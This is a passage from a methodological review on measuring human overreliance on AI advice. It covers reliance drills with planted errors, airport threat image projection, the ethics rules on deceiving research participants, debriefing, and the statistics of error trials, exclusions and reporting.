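As of October 2026, no organisation seems to have published results from a reliance drill. Hunter and colleagues outlined a trial with about 150 medical students, in which one group would answer exam questions alone, a second would have AI help, and a third would have the same help plus one or two drills with feedback. They suggest counting the questions that more people answered correctly in the unaided group than in an aided group. This measure would be noisy, because the unaided group would do better on nearly half of the questions even if the AI had no effect.

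The closest published case comes from teaching. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), students configured their own chatbots while a mechanism they could neither see nor switch off rewrote some replies to be wrong but still fluent. The mechanism acted only when a separate model gave the student's configuration a low rating, so the students who wrote the weakest instructions were likely to see the most errors. That may be good teaching, but a reliance experiment with this design would confound students' gullibility with their skill at writing instructions.

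Regulators have begun to suggest similar tests. *Human review*, part of the audit guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an optional way to check that human review is meaningful. The EDPS checklist includes regularly introducing "red team" anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond, but only where the test harms neither their work nor the people affected by it.

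### Fake threats in real luggage

Airports have planted test items in live screening for decades. According to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), the US aviation regulator was then introducing scanners that inserted fictional threats at random and recorded how staff responded. The technique, called threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's real bag. It measures vigilance more than reliance, because staff have to notice the threat and are given no advice to follow.

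*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) describes software that adds fictional threats to the images of 1% to 4% of bags. When a security officer reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, the officer inspects the bag again without it. EU rules require extra training for officers who score too low, and some airports tie rewards or penalties to the score.

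Airports use projection partly because people tend to miss things they rarely see, and real bombs are extremely rare. Extra targets and regular feedback should keep officers alert, but the evidence that this improves detection of real threats is indirect. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 officers at one European airport, and they had no comparison group that worked without projection.

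Buser and colleagues' data are much better evidence that projection measures skill. Officers' scores predicted the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An earlier study had found such a link in one data set but not in another. Buser and colleagues also found that each officer needs about 100 projections before 70% of the variation between officers' scores reflects real differences between them. They recommend at least 80% when a score has consequences for the officer, which by their formula would take about 170 projections.

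At the airport's rate of 2.9% of bags, an officer sees 100 projections in about 3,400 bags. At one drill per thousand emails, a doctor would need 100,000 emails to reach 100 drills, which would take about nine years at 50 emails per working day. The number required may differ for emails, but a single failed drill is clearly very little evidence about one doctor. Drills can still be used to estimate a hospital's overall failure rate. If 500 doctors each have one drill and 30% fail, the margin of error on that rate is about 4 percentage points.

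Projection has also shown how performance changes during a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, summarises a study in which detection under high workload fell by 2% after ten minutes, then faster as the shift went on. The EU limits officers to 20 minutes at the screen, although the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance develops over time.

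### What planted errors do to staff

Critics of planted tests worry that staff will learn to spot planted items instead of real ones. Some airport officers say they recognise projected threats because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 officers rate 600 projected images. The officers judged that 34% of the images contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

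To measure how much the flaws matter, the same researchers then had 83 other officers search these images for threats (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*). Threats that lay at an odd angle to the other items were easier to find, but the researchers estimate that removing this clue would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The choice of bags mattered more. Detection was about 10 points lower when the researchers left out simple, uncluttered images, and a real smuggler would presumably choose a cluttered bag. Officers do seem to search for threats instead of flaws, but their scores overstate how well they would detect real threats.

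The ratio of planted to real errors in AI advice may matter as much as what the errors look like. If an aid errs on 2% of emails and the hospital plants one error per thousand emails, only one error in 21 is planted. If the aid errs on one email in 10,000, ten errors in every 11 are planted, and a doctor who spots a mistake will usually be right to assume it is a drill. That could make doctors slower to report a real fault. Reusing mistakes that the system has made before would make planted errors harder to recognise, but it would not reduce their share of all errors.

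Drills might also make people distrust a good aid. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and add that staff may switch to AI tools that the organisation doesn't monitor. The spacecraft experiments are mildly reassuring, because students' trust recovered after an early failure and they kept checking. But doctors have less time to check than those students did. An organisation could measure any loss of trust by starting drills for a random half of its staff first and comparing how often each half rejects correct advice.

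Planting errors in AI advice carries a greater risk of direct harm than planting fictional guns in luggage screening. Missing a fictional gun can't hurt anyone, but a planted medical error replaces advice that was probably right. A doctor who believes the error might repeat it to a patient on the phone, which blocking an email wouldn't prevent. Live drills are therefore safest where every decision has to pass through one step that the organisation can stop.

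Where no such step exists, researchers can study the errors an aid makes on its own. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), journalists used an AI tool to make short news videos, and an editor looked for problems in the results. The editor attributed 11 major errors to the AI, which the journalists had filmed without correcting, and four to other causes. Finished videos contain only the errors that got through, so they can't show what share the journalists caught. To calculate that share, a researcher would have to save the AI's original drafts, have an expert mark every error in them, and count how many reached the final version.

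## Deceiving participants about the aid

A reliance drill works only if the doctor mistakes a planted error for the aid's ordinary advice. Laboratory experiments often need similar concealment, because participants who know which recommendations the researcher altered can reject them without looking at the case. Researchers have to decide how much to hide and whether they also need to say anything false. Ethics rules restrict these choices, which also affect what the experiment measures.

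### False statements and omissions

Researchers can mislead participants about who produced the advice, how accurate that source is, whether the errors are deliberate, and what the study is for. They can do so by saying something untrue or by leaving something out. Athabasca University's *Principle E*, a teaching page on the ethical principles that the American Psychological Association (APA) published in 1982, also distinguishes concealing information from misinforming people. It identifies consent as the ethical problem, since participants might have refused to take part if they had known the truth.

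In their chest X-ray experiment, Gaube and colleagues told half of the physicians that their advice came from "CHEST-AI", a system that did not exist. The researchers also supplied plausible X-ray findings to support the wrong diagnoses, and the instructions did not mention this.

Other studies in this field misled participants less:

| Study | What participants read | What was true |
|---|---|---|
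| Gaube and colleagues | an AI, or a named radiologist, performs on par with experts | a panel prepared the advice and made two of eight diagnoses wrong |
| Skitka's cockpit experiment | the monitor can miss events or give wrong instructions, and the gauges are always right | the monitor failed on 12 of 100 events |
| Reichenbach's spacecraft experiment | the aid is highly reliable but not perfect, and the session will last five blocks | the session lasted one block or four |
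| Vicente and Matute's tissue samples | for one group, 20% of the recommendations are wrong | 16.7% were wrong |
| Kokje's face matching with delayed advice | the model can be wrong | a real model was right on 92.5% of pairs |

Skitka and Kokje did not tell participants the aid's error rate, but they said nothing false about it. Reichenbach described the aid accurately but gave participants a false session length, which was much less likely to bother anyone afterwards than a false statement about the aid.

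A true statement about the aid's accuracy can also mislead participants. The classifier in the hotel-review study was right on 86% of reviews, but its advice was right on only half of the reviews that participants saw, so quoting the 86% figure to them would have overstated the accuracy of the advice they received. An accuracy figure should therefore describe the cases that participants will see.

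### What the ethics rules require

The APA's current code, in force since 2017, lets psychologists use deception only if the study's significant scientific, educational or applied value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. They may not deceive people about research that is likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when the person finishes and no later than the end of data collection, and must let participants withdraw their data.

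The requirement to consider other methods is demanding for overreliance studies, because real systems already make errors that researchers could use. A researcher who scripts errors should be able to explain why naturally occurring ones would not answer the question. Brigham Young University's guidance for researchers, *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure*, likewise makes the lead researcher responsible for showing that the alternatives are inadequate.

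The APA is revising its ethics code. The Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) reported that 66 groups had commented on a draft. APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, a programme for its August 2026 convention, includes a session on the current draft. Researchers should check which version applies when they submit a study.

In the United States, research that federal agencies conduct or support must also follow the Common Rule, which the government publishes online in the eCFR. It offers two routes for a study that misleads people. Under one, an institutional review board, the committee that vets research on people, may approve a consent procedure that omits or alters information. The board has to find that:

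- the research involves no more than minimal risk to participants;
- researchers could not practicably carry it out without the alteration;
- if it uses identifiable private information, they could not practicably use that information in another form;
- the alteration will not harm participants' rights and welfare;
- whenever appropriate, participants will receive further relevant information afterwards.

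The other route exempts "benign behavioral interventions" from the ordinary review. Participants must be adults who agree in advance, and the study must meet conditions on privacy. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a lasting adverse effect, and the researcher must have no reason to expect that people will find it offensive or embarrassing. If the study deceives people about its nature or purposes, the exemption applies only if they agreed to take part knowing that they would be unaware of these or misled about them.

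The regulation mentions deception about "the nature or purposes of the research". It is unclear whether a false accuracy figure for an aid falls under that phrase, so it is safer to obtain the agreement anyway. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* encourages researchers to consider this kind of advance notice.

HHS (2017), a set of recommendations from an advisory committee to the US health department, gives examples of what the exemption covers. Restaurant customers may join a study after learning that the researchers will reveal some aspects only at the end. Students may work on a word puzzle that has no solution. A simulated dating app that ends with every student being rejected does not qualify, even if the students know that the researchers are withholding something, because many would feel ashamed or humiliated. The committee reads "brief" as a few minutes to a few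 hours within a single day, so a study like the spacecraft experiment, with training and testing on separate days, would probably need another route.

Gaube and colleagues' study was exempt from full review under the Common Rule, though their article does not name the exemption category. According to the article, the researchers told physicians that participation was voluntary and anonymous and would take 10 to 15 minutes. The article mentions no warning that some of the information would be false.

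Europe has no single equivalent of the Common Rule for behavioural studies, and national bodies and local committees set most of the conditions. The British Psychological Society's *Code of Human Research Ethics* accepts deception only where it is essential to the results, the research has strong scientific merit, and the researchers have a plan to manage risk and relieve harm. It also considers deception inappropriate if participants are likely to object, or to feel uncomfortable or angry, when they learn the truth. Researchers can test this in a pilot by revealing the design to a few people and asking whether they mind.

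### Why economists avoid deception

Experimental economists have a stricter norm against false instructions, and the journal *Experimental Economics* does not publish studies that use them. Their main reason is that all researchers rely on participants believing instructions, and a researcher who lies benefits from that belief while weakening it for later researchers.

Overreliance studies depend heavily on participants believing what researchers tell them. Suppose people told that an aid is 95% accurate follow 30% of its wrong advice if they believe the figure and 15% if they don't. If a quarter of participants have learned to doubt instructions, the study measures about 26%. The researcher cannot tell from that number whether people were checking the aid or had stopped believing researchers.

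The evidence that deception causes this damage is mixed. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, deceived some participants, told them so, and invited everyone to a later study. Deception changed which people came back and, to a lesser extent, how they behaved. Barrera and Simpson (2012), in *Much Ado About Deception*, tested people who had experienced deception and people who had only heard about it, and concluded that neither experience affected the validity of results. Both studies used students in laboratories, whereas many current experiments use online panels, where one person may take part in hundreds of studies.

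The American Economic Association's trial registry published the plan for the Pakistani physicians' trial 20 days before its intended start. The researchers put the number of flawed cases in a hidden field, but the public abstract mentioned "deliberately introduced errors", so any physician who looked up the trial could have learned about them. Researchers who register a study with planted errors need to ensure that the public fields reveal no more than the consent form does, and disclose the rest when data collection ends.

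### How disclosure changes the result

If the instructions don't mention errors, participants may reasonably assume that a university wouldn't give them a faulty tool, so the overreliance rate partly measures their trust in the researchers. If the instructions reveal that the researchers planted errors, participants expect more errors and may also check the advice to avoid being fooled, a motive they would not have at work.

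The invented figures below assume two-option cases with 25% of the advice wrong.

| Instruction | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about errors | 40% | 10% | 82.5% |
| "Some of the advice may be wrong" | 30% | 12% | 83.5% |
| "We have planted errors in the advice" | 15% | 30% | 73.8% |

Participants who know about the planted errors follow wrong advice least often, but they also reject right advice, so their accuracy is the lowest of any group. A researcher could therefore produce evidence that people rely too much on AI by not mentioning the errors, or that they rely too little by announcing them.

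The most informative wording is the one closest to what real users know. Commercial chatbots usually carry a notice that they can make mistakes, so a general warning is realistic for them. A hospital's diagnostic software may come with a published accuracy figure. Real users are almost never told that someone inserted errors on purpose, except in drills. If researchers are unsure which wording fits, they can randomly assign participants to one of two wordings and report how far the results differ. The effect can persist despite a warning, as the spacecraft experiments showed.

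Researchers can usually hide a study's purpose without saying anything false. "We are studying how people make decisions with AI" is true but doesn't mention the interest in overreliance. A cover story such as "we are testing how easy this screen is to read" is more deceptive than most studies need.

### Designs without false statements

The simplest design that avoids deception uses a real model, draws cases at random and tells participants the model's true accuracy. Khanna and colleagues drew their medical students' questions at random. With this design, a researcher could truthfully tell every student that GPT-4o was right on about 73% of the question bank, although some students would see one error and others seven.

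If the researcher needs more errors than random sampling gives, the instructions can disclose this in general terms: "The model is right on 95% of cases. We chose the cases you will see, so it may do better or worse on them." This is honest but makes people warier. Omitting the figure and saying only that some advice may be wrong avoids that problem, but participants then guess the accuracy themselves.

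Researchers can sometimes compare the effects of labeling advice as AI or human without lying to participants. They can have a real model and a real radiologist assess the same cases and keep only those on which both gave the same diagnosis, so that either label is true. This makes wrong advice harder to find. If the model is wrong on 25% of yes-or-no cases, the radiologist is wrong on 20%, and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on about 50 cases in 1,000. These shared errors are also likely to be especially plausible.

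Varying the stated accuracy independently of the real one is harder, because some groups normally have to read a false figure. Random sampling can help. If an aid is wrong on 15% of cases and the researcher divides a large set of its past results into random batches of 20, about one batch in seven will contain exactly one error, and about one in ten will contain five. Each participant draws a batch at random and reads its true score, such as "right on 19 of 20" or "right on 15 of 20". The researcher can then compare people who drew different scores but use the same aid. Choosing the batches by hand would deceive participants, because they would mistake a selected score for a typical one.

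Economists have another method, the conditional information lottery, which Bardsley (2000) described in *Control Without Deception*. Participants learn that only one of several rounds is real and determines their pay, but not which one. In an overreliance study, the real round might use advice from a model that is wrong 5% of the time, while the researcher scripts the advice in the other 19 rounds and includes four errors. Since only the real round pays, participants should treat every recommendation as if the model had produced it. Those who don't follow this reasoning will expect errors in about a fifth of the rounds and check more often, so the instructions need a comprehension question.

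Advance agreement is a compromise. Researchers tell participants beforehand that they will withhold some information, or that some information may be inaccurate, and that they will explain everything at the end. Participants who continue have agreed to be deceived without knowing what the deception is. This may make them more suspicious, but not of the aid in particular.

### When there is no AI at all

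Some studies tell participants that an AI is helping them when nothing is. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, ran two such experiments, in which 369 and 100 people solved word puzzles. Some participants believed that an AI was adapting the puzzles to support them, but the difficulty was the same for everyone. The belief raised people's expectations of their own performance, and those expectations persisted after the task.

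People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, but this may be because people who are good at word puzzles expect to do well. In a later experiment, reported in *"AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same"* (2024), Kloft, Welsch and colleagues told people that a non-existent AI would either improve or worsen their performance on a letter-recognition task. Participants tended to do somewhat better with the sham AI whichever description they had read, and the negative description did not lower their expectations.

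Sham AI could separate omission errors caused by merely believing that an alarm is running from those caused by experience with an alarm that usually works. Suppose people catch 80 of 100 faults when monitoring unaided, 55 with a working alarm that stays silent on those faults, and 65 when they only believe that an alarm is running. Then 15 of the 25 additional misses come from the belief alone, and the other ten come from experience. The sham group's figure holds only until people notice a fault that the alarm should have caught.

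Medical trials avoid lying about placebos by telling patients that they may receive one. An overreliance study can do the same by telling participants, "Half of the participants have a working alarm and half have one that never sounds. You will not know which you have." People will then think their alarm is as likely to be broken as to work, so a study with this disclosure probably understates how much a trusted alarm makes them relax.

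### Correcting what participants believe

Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the study was about and correcting any false beliefs it gave them. One aim of Athabasca University's *Principle H* is to remove possible harmful effects of deception. In an overreliance study, the harm is often that participants learn a wrong fact. The trial by Teng and colleagues tested students, some of whom will soon be prescribing medicines. Those who saw misleading explanations endorsed about 16 planted errors on average, compared with about five such answers in the group without explanations.

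If the debriefing says only that "some of the advice was wrong", such a student can't tell which. It should go through each error case, giving the wrong advice, the right answer and the detail that reveals the error. Researchers who checked beforehand that each error was detectable will already have written down that detail. People often keep using false information after seeing it corrected, so researchers can also ask a few of the questions again to test whether the correction worked.

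Debriefing participants early shortens the time they hold a false belief, but they may then describe the deception to colleagues or other online workers who haven't yet taken part. The researcher can give everyone the correct answers as soon as they finish and explain the design once data collection ends. If the study runs for months, the APA's preference for explaining deception when each person finishes is a reason not to wait, and the researcher may have to rely on asking participants not to discuss the study.

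Hunter and colleagues go further in their proposed trial with medical students, who would get feedback after each planted error before the test continues. They would plant errors only on questions that don't count towards the score, so students wouldn't lose marks for following them. The feedback protects students from learning the error but changes how they treat later advice, which is the purpose of a training exercise but complicates measuring their reliance. Hunter and colleagues suggest an optional extra group that sees the planted errors without feedback, which would show how much difference the feedback makes.

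Participants who quit halfway never reach the debriefing page. If 50 of 500 leave after seeing wrong medical advice, the researcher needs another way to debrief them, such as a message through the recruitment site. Letting people withdraw their data can also bias the result. If 60 of 200 participants follow a planted error and ten of those 60 withdraw their data out of embarrassment, the measured rate of following the error falls from 30% to 26%. Researchers should report how many people withdrew their data.

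### Professionals and planted errors at work

A radiologist who accepts a wrong diagnosis has apparently failed at their job, whereas a lay participant who misjudges a hotel review has lost nothing. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, 38 of the 138 radiologists got the diagnosis wrong on both cases with wrong advice. For them, learning of the deception is closer to the staged dating rejection than to the unsolvable puzzle. A truthful debriefing can soften it by explaining that specialists designed the errors to be plausible and that more than a quarter of the radiologists got both cases wrong. The article describes the consent procedure in detail but mentions no debriefing.

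Professionals also risk more if their results leak. One way to meet the privacy conditions of the Common Rule's exemption is to show that disclosure would not damage participants' employability or reputation. Collecting results without names is the simplest protection, although colleagues in a small hospital department may still recognize "the senior registrar with nine years' experience."

These problems are greater in a reliance drill, because its aim is to identify individual staff who miss errors. Hunter and colleagues' procedure includes risk assessment and debriefing but no consent step. The APA's code lets psychologists study factors related to job effectiveness without consent only if there is no risk to participants' employability and their confidentiality is protected. A drill that reports individual failures to a manager would have difficulty meeting either condition. These codes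 may not cover an organisation that runs drills only for training, though its staff face the same problems.

Employers can still ask for consent by telling staff that a small number of drafts over the next year will contain planted errors, and who will see the results, without announcing the dates. Airport screeners already work on similar terms. Staff must also be able to refuse without penalty, which is difficult when refusing looks like an admission of fault, so an outside researcher should keep the list of who agreed.

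Knowing that drills exist will probably make staff check more carefully, so the results will reflect how staff behave in a hospital that runs drills. That matters little if the hospital plans to continue them. However, the patient who receives the email is the person most exposed to a planted medical error, and the doctors' signed consent does not cover the patient.

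## Number of error trials, exclusions and analysis

An overreliance study usually contains much less evidence than you would expect from its total number of responses. In the third face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 86 people gave 10,320 answers. In each of the two conditions with advice, only 258 answers were about faces that the model got wrong, and they covered just nine pairs of faces. The researchers acknowledge that they may have had too little statistical power on these trials to detect a real difference.

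### One critical trial per person

Suppose a new interface would cut the share of people who follow an aid's first wrong recommendation from 20% to 10%. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. With n people in each group and one answer from each, the standard error of the difference is:

√((0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / n) = 0.5 / √n

The true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power. Solving 0.10 = 2.8 × 0.5/√n gives n = 196. The usual formula also allows for the slightly larger standard error that applies if the groups do not differ, and gives 199 per group, or 398 people in total. If only three quarters of people would get the critical case right without the aid, the study needs about 265 per group, because the others cannot overrely under the narrow definition.

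The spacecraft experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues was much smaller. Nine of 44 students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, compared with two of 44 who had already seen it fail. The p-value of about 0.05 given earlier comes from Fisher's exact test. If the earlier failure had made no difference, there would be about a 2.5% chance that two or fewer of the 11 misled students were in the group that had seen the aid fail. An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as likely, so the p-value is 0.049.

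The difference between the groups is 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 30. The data are therefore consistent with an early failure having almost no effect and with it protecting almost a third of people. If the true rates were 20% and 5%, a study would need 76 people per group for 80% power. With 44 per group, the chance of detecting that difference is only slightly above 50%.

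### Several error trials per person

Giving each person several error trials produces more answers, but answers from the same person tend to be alike. Someone who copies the aid on one case is more likely to copy it on the next. The correlation between a person's answers measures this similarity, from 0 if knowing one answer doesn't help predict the next to 1 if each person either always or never follows the aid. In the earlier example, where half of the participants follow 10% of wrong advice and the other half follow 50%, the correlation is 0.19.

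The number of independent answers that a study's data are worth is:

Effective trials = people × trials / (1 + (trials − 1) × correlation)

With 100 people, six error trials each and a correlation of 0.3, the 600 answers are worth 600/2.5 = 240.

| Error trials per person | Answers from 100 people | Worth, if correlation is 0.1 | Worth, if correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
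| 3 | 300 | 250 | 188 |
| 6 | 600 | 400 | 240 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 571 | 279 |
| 24 | 2,400 | 727 | 304 |

If the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.3, 100 people give no more information than 333 independent answers, however many errors they see. Detecting the drop from 20% to 10% takes 83 people per group with six errors each and 72 with twelve, only 11 fewer. By the later errors, many participants will also know that the aid can fail.

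The formula applies when each person uses only one interface. If each person uses both, their general tendency to follow advice cancels out. With a correlation of 0.3, 100 people who see three errors in each interface give as precise a comparison as about 360 people divided between the interfaces. This assumes that the interface affects everyone equally and that nothing carries over from one interface to the other.

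Researchers rarely know in advance how strongly each participant's answers will correlate, so they can plan for a range of correlations. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), each clinician judged four cases, and the researchers checked that 250 clinicians would be enough for correlations from 0.1 to 0.4. By the design-effect formula, those 1,000 answers give about as much information as 769 independent answers if the correlation is 0.1, and 455 if it is 0.4.

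A pilot gives better information about how many participants are needed. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) fitted a statistical model to answers from 57 pilot participants and used it to simulate studies with 100 to 500 participants. With 300 participants, the simulated studies detected the effects more than 80% of the time. However, a pilot of 57 can easily overestimate an effect, which makes the main study too small, so it is safer to simulate a smaller effect as well.

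Other researchers use a default effect size. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) uses f = 0.25, for which a standard calculation gives 230 participants. For two groups, f = 0.25 is a difference of half a standard deviation. On a single trial where about 30% of people follow wrong advice, that is about 23 percentage points, more than most interface changes are likely to achieve. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) also starts from a generic "medium" effect. A default does not account for the number of errors each person sees, which largely determines what the study can detect.

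### Errors are a sample too

Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about an aid's errors in general, not only the ones they showed. Suppose the share of people who follow an error varies from one error to another with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An average over six errors then has a standard error of 20/√6, or about 8 points, from the choice of errors alone. The margin of error is at least 16 points, even with 10,000 participants, because adding participants only makes the estimate more precise for those six errors. With 30 errors, the margin falls to about 7 points.

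The result of an analysis can depend on whether it compares answers or items. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car study, participants rejected 46.5% of the wrong advice when the assessments based on photographs and specifications disagreed, and 31.2% when they agreed. Each percentage comes from 480 answers. If those answers were all independent, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a million studies. But the answers concerned only eight cars in each category. When the researchers compared the cars instead of the answers, the p-value was 0.086, so the difference may be due only to the choice of cars.

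A comparison between interfaces suffers less from this problem if both groups see the same errors, because the difficulty of each error affects both groups. However, one interface may still help with some errors and not others. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested a classifier that detects cues in an email, such as time pressure, and uses them to decide whether the email is fraudulent. When the classifier was wrong, people who saw its cues were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer (p = 0.047). Each group had about 90 people, but all the errors they saw came from at most six emails, so the cues might help less with errors on other emails.

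A researcher can fix this problem without recruiting more participants by preparing 60 errors and showing each person six at random, instead of showing everyone the same six.

### A model with people and cases

Mixed-effects logistic regression is the standard way to allow for differences between people and between cases in one analysis. It predicts the probability p that a person follows a piece of wrong advice:

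log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + interface effect + person + case

The left side is the log-odds, which turns a probability into a number that can take any value. The baseline and the interface effect are the same for everybody. The "person" term is positive for people who follow advice more than average, and the "case" term is positive for errors that are more persuasive than average. The model treats both terms as random draws from bell curves and estimates their widths.

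In an invented example, the baseline log-odds of following an error are −0.85, and a new interface lowers them by 0.5. A typical person follows a typical error 30% of the time with the old interface and 21% with the new one. For a careful person (−0.8) and a persuasive error (+1.2), the log-odds are −0.85 − 0.8 + 1.2 = −0.45 with the old interface, or 39%, and −0.95 with the new one, or 28%.

After Kokje and colleagues allowed for whether the model was right, the variance in the first face-matching experiment was 1.52 between face pairs and 0.65 between participants. Accuracy therefore depended more on the faces than on the participants. Mishra and colleagues found substantial variation between cars and practically none between participants. Their participants could still have differed in how much they relied on the aid, because the analysis modelled correct answers on all trials together.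 Someone who follows most advice does better than average when it is right and worse when it is wrong, and these effects largely cancel out. To measure how much people differ in overreliance, a researcher has to model the error trials separately.

The formula assumes that the interface has the same effect on every error. If the interface exposes only two of six errors, the formula will give too narrow an interval for errors in general. Researchers can let the interface effect vary by case, but six errors are too few to estimate that variation well.

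### Reading an inconclusive result

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 56 psychology students steer a simulated ship to avoid a collision, with an aid that recommended which way to turn. Half of the students also saw how confident the aid was. On eight trials, the aid recommended the worse turn. Students who saw its confidence followed 60.6% of these recommendations, and the others followed 51.3% (p = 0.27).

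The published standard errors imply a 95% interval of about −8 to +26 points for the effect of showing confidence on how often students followed wrong advice. The effect could be a slight reduction or a large increase, so the result doesn't establish that showing confidence makes no difference.

The paper also reports a Bayes factor of 0.45, meaning that the results were 0.45 times as likely if the display makes some difference as if it makes none. If the two hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, the probability of no difference is now about 69%. By a common convention, Bayes factors between one third and three are weak evidence either way. For all turn recommendations together, the Bayes factor was 0.32, which Pharmer and colleagues call "credible evidence of no difference". That is only just below one third, and from the same starting point it gives a 76% probability of no difference.

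The students' scores also show how little information eight error trials per student can add. The scores varied about as much as they would if the correlation between a student's answers were 0.3, so the 448 answers gave about as much information as 137 independent ones. Detecting a difference of 9.3 points with 80% power would have taken about 180 students per group instead of 28. To show that a difference is too small to matter, a researcher first chooses the smallest difference that would matter and then checks that the confidence interval excludes anything larger. With a limit of 10 points and scores this variable, that also takes large groups, of about 170 people each. Mishra and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect differences in accuracy of 3.7 points or more between interfaces, and did not treat smaller differences as evidence of no effect.

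### Exclusion rules that remove the most reliant people

Online studies usually exclude inattentive participants, but a badly chosen attention check can also remove people who rely heavily on the aid. In each block, Kokje and colleagues included a pair of faces showing a man and a woman, with advice that they were the same person. They excluded anyone who failed two or more of these checks. This rule might exclude someone who pressed keys at random, but it would also exclude an attentive participant who copied every recommendation. It did little harm here, as it removed only two people across the three experiments.

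The check could do much more harm in other experiments. Suppose that 10 of 100 people copy all the advice with one interface and 20 of 100 do with another, while everyone else follows 20% of wrong advice. The true rates of following wrong advice are then 28% and 36%. If the check removes all the copiers, both rates become 20% and the difference between the interfaces disappears. The check would work better with correct advice or none, because copiers would then pass and people pressing keys at random would still fail about half the time.

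Other common rules have similar effects:

- Copying is quick, so a minimum completion time can remove copiers. Researchers can set the limit at the shortest time in which pilot participants could read the cases.
- A rule against scoring below 50% removes every copier if more than half of the advice is wrong.
- In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, the researchers excluded people who, three or more times, first agreed with the advice and then switched to the opposite answer. Those people may have been careless, but the rule selects participants by how they responded to the aid, which is what the study measures.

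Exclusions can also remove more people from one group than another. Bogani and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or left the browser tab more than three times. This removed 9% of participants in the email study and 38% in a second study, where people identified sparrows. People without an aid have the most reason to leave the tab to look up a sparrow. If some did, the rule would remove some of the most diligent people from the comparison group and make the aid look better than it is.

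The used-car study had safer exclusion rules because none of them depended on whether people followed the advice. Participants had to pass a comprehension test before the main task, and the questionnaires included two items that told people which answer to choose. A form field that humans would not see caught automated programs. However, the comprehension test had an extra question for participants who would see the separate assessments, which could have excluded more people from that group.

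Researchers should set the exclusion rules before collecting data, report how many people each rule removed from each group, and repeat the analysis with everyone included. If excluded participants left no usable answers, researchers can calculate the lowest and highest possible rates by assuming that none or all of them followed the error. For example, if 10% of participants are missing and 30% of the rest followed the error, the rate for the whole group is between 27% and 37%.

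### When a condition changes first answers

Random assignment makes the groups comparable as a whole, but if the interface affects first answers, the people counted in the narrow overreliance rate may differ between groups.

As before, we assume that in a two-option case with wrong advice, one in ten people who know the answer switch to the advice, while six in ten lucky guessers do. Suppose 60 of 100 people know the answer with interface A, but only 40 do with interface B because they expect help and study the case less.

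| Per 100 people | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Know the answer | 60 | 40 |
| Guess it correctly | 20 | 30 |
| First answer right | 80 | 70 |
| Switch to the wrong advice | 18 | 22 |
| **Overreliance rate** | **23%** | **31%** |
| Final answer wrong | 38 | 52 |

Neither people who knew the right answer nor people who guessed it were more likely to switch with Interface B. Its switching rate is higher only because more of its right answers are lucky guesses. The rate can also be misleadingly low if only the most knowledgeable people still answer correctly at first.

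The same problem may explain part of the difference in overreliance between the two aids in von Felten and colleagues' disease-classification study, because the skewed aid also changed people's first answers.

Differences between conditions can also affect measures based on an ideal decision-maker. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that compared people who saw advice immediately with people who answered first. Both groups performed about equally well, but the best achievable score differed between the conditions, as did the score for a simple strategy such as always following the aid. Relative to those two scores, people who answered first did better.

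The final error rate on all wrong-advice trials (38% against 52% in the example) avoids the problem because it includes everyone. Researchers can report it beside the narrow rate and each group's first-answer accuracy. Equal first-answer accuracy is reassuring but does not prove that the same kinds of people were right in each group. A stronger approach is to measure each person's unaided skill before assigning them to an interface, and compare people of similar skill.

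### Reporting checklist

| Decision | What to report |
|---|---|
| Cases | number of cases, who determined the right answers, and unaided accuracy on each case |
| Wrong advice | whether it was scripted or natural, the model and version, the full text, and the number of different errors |
| Error rate | the share of wrong advice overall and for each recognisable type of case, and any accuracy figure participants saw |
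| Order | how many correct recommendations came before the first error, and any practice errors or outcome feedback |
| Protocol | what each screen showed, when the advice appeared, and how many answers people gave |
| Comparison | what the comparison group saw, and its results on the error trials alone |
| Participants and pay | how the researchers recruited people, the pay formula, and what copying every recommendation would have earned |
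| Disclosure | the exact wording about the aid and its errors, any false statements, and the debriefing |
| Sample size | the smallest difference the researchers planned to detect, the assumed correlation, and the number of error trials per person |
| Exclusions | each rule, when the researchers set it, how many people it removed from each group, and the results without exclusions |
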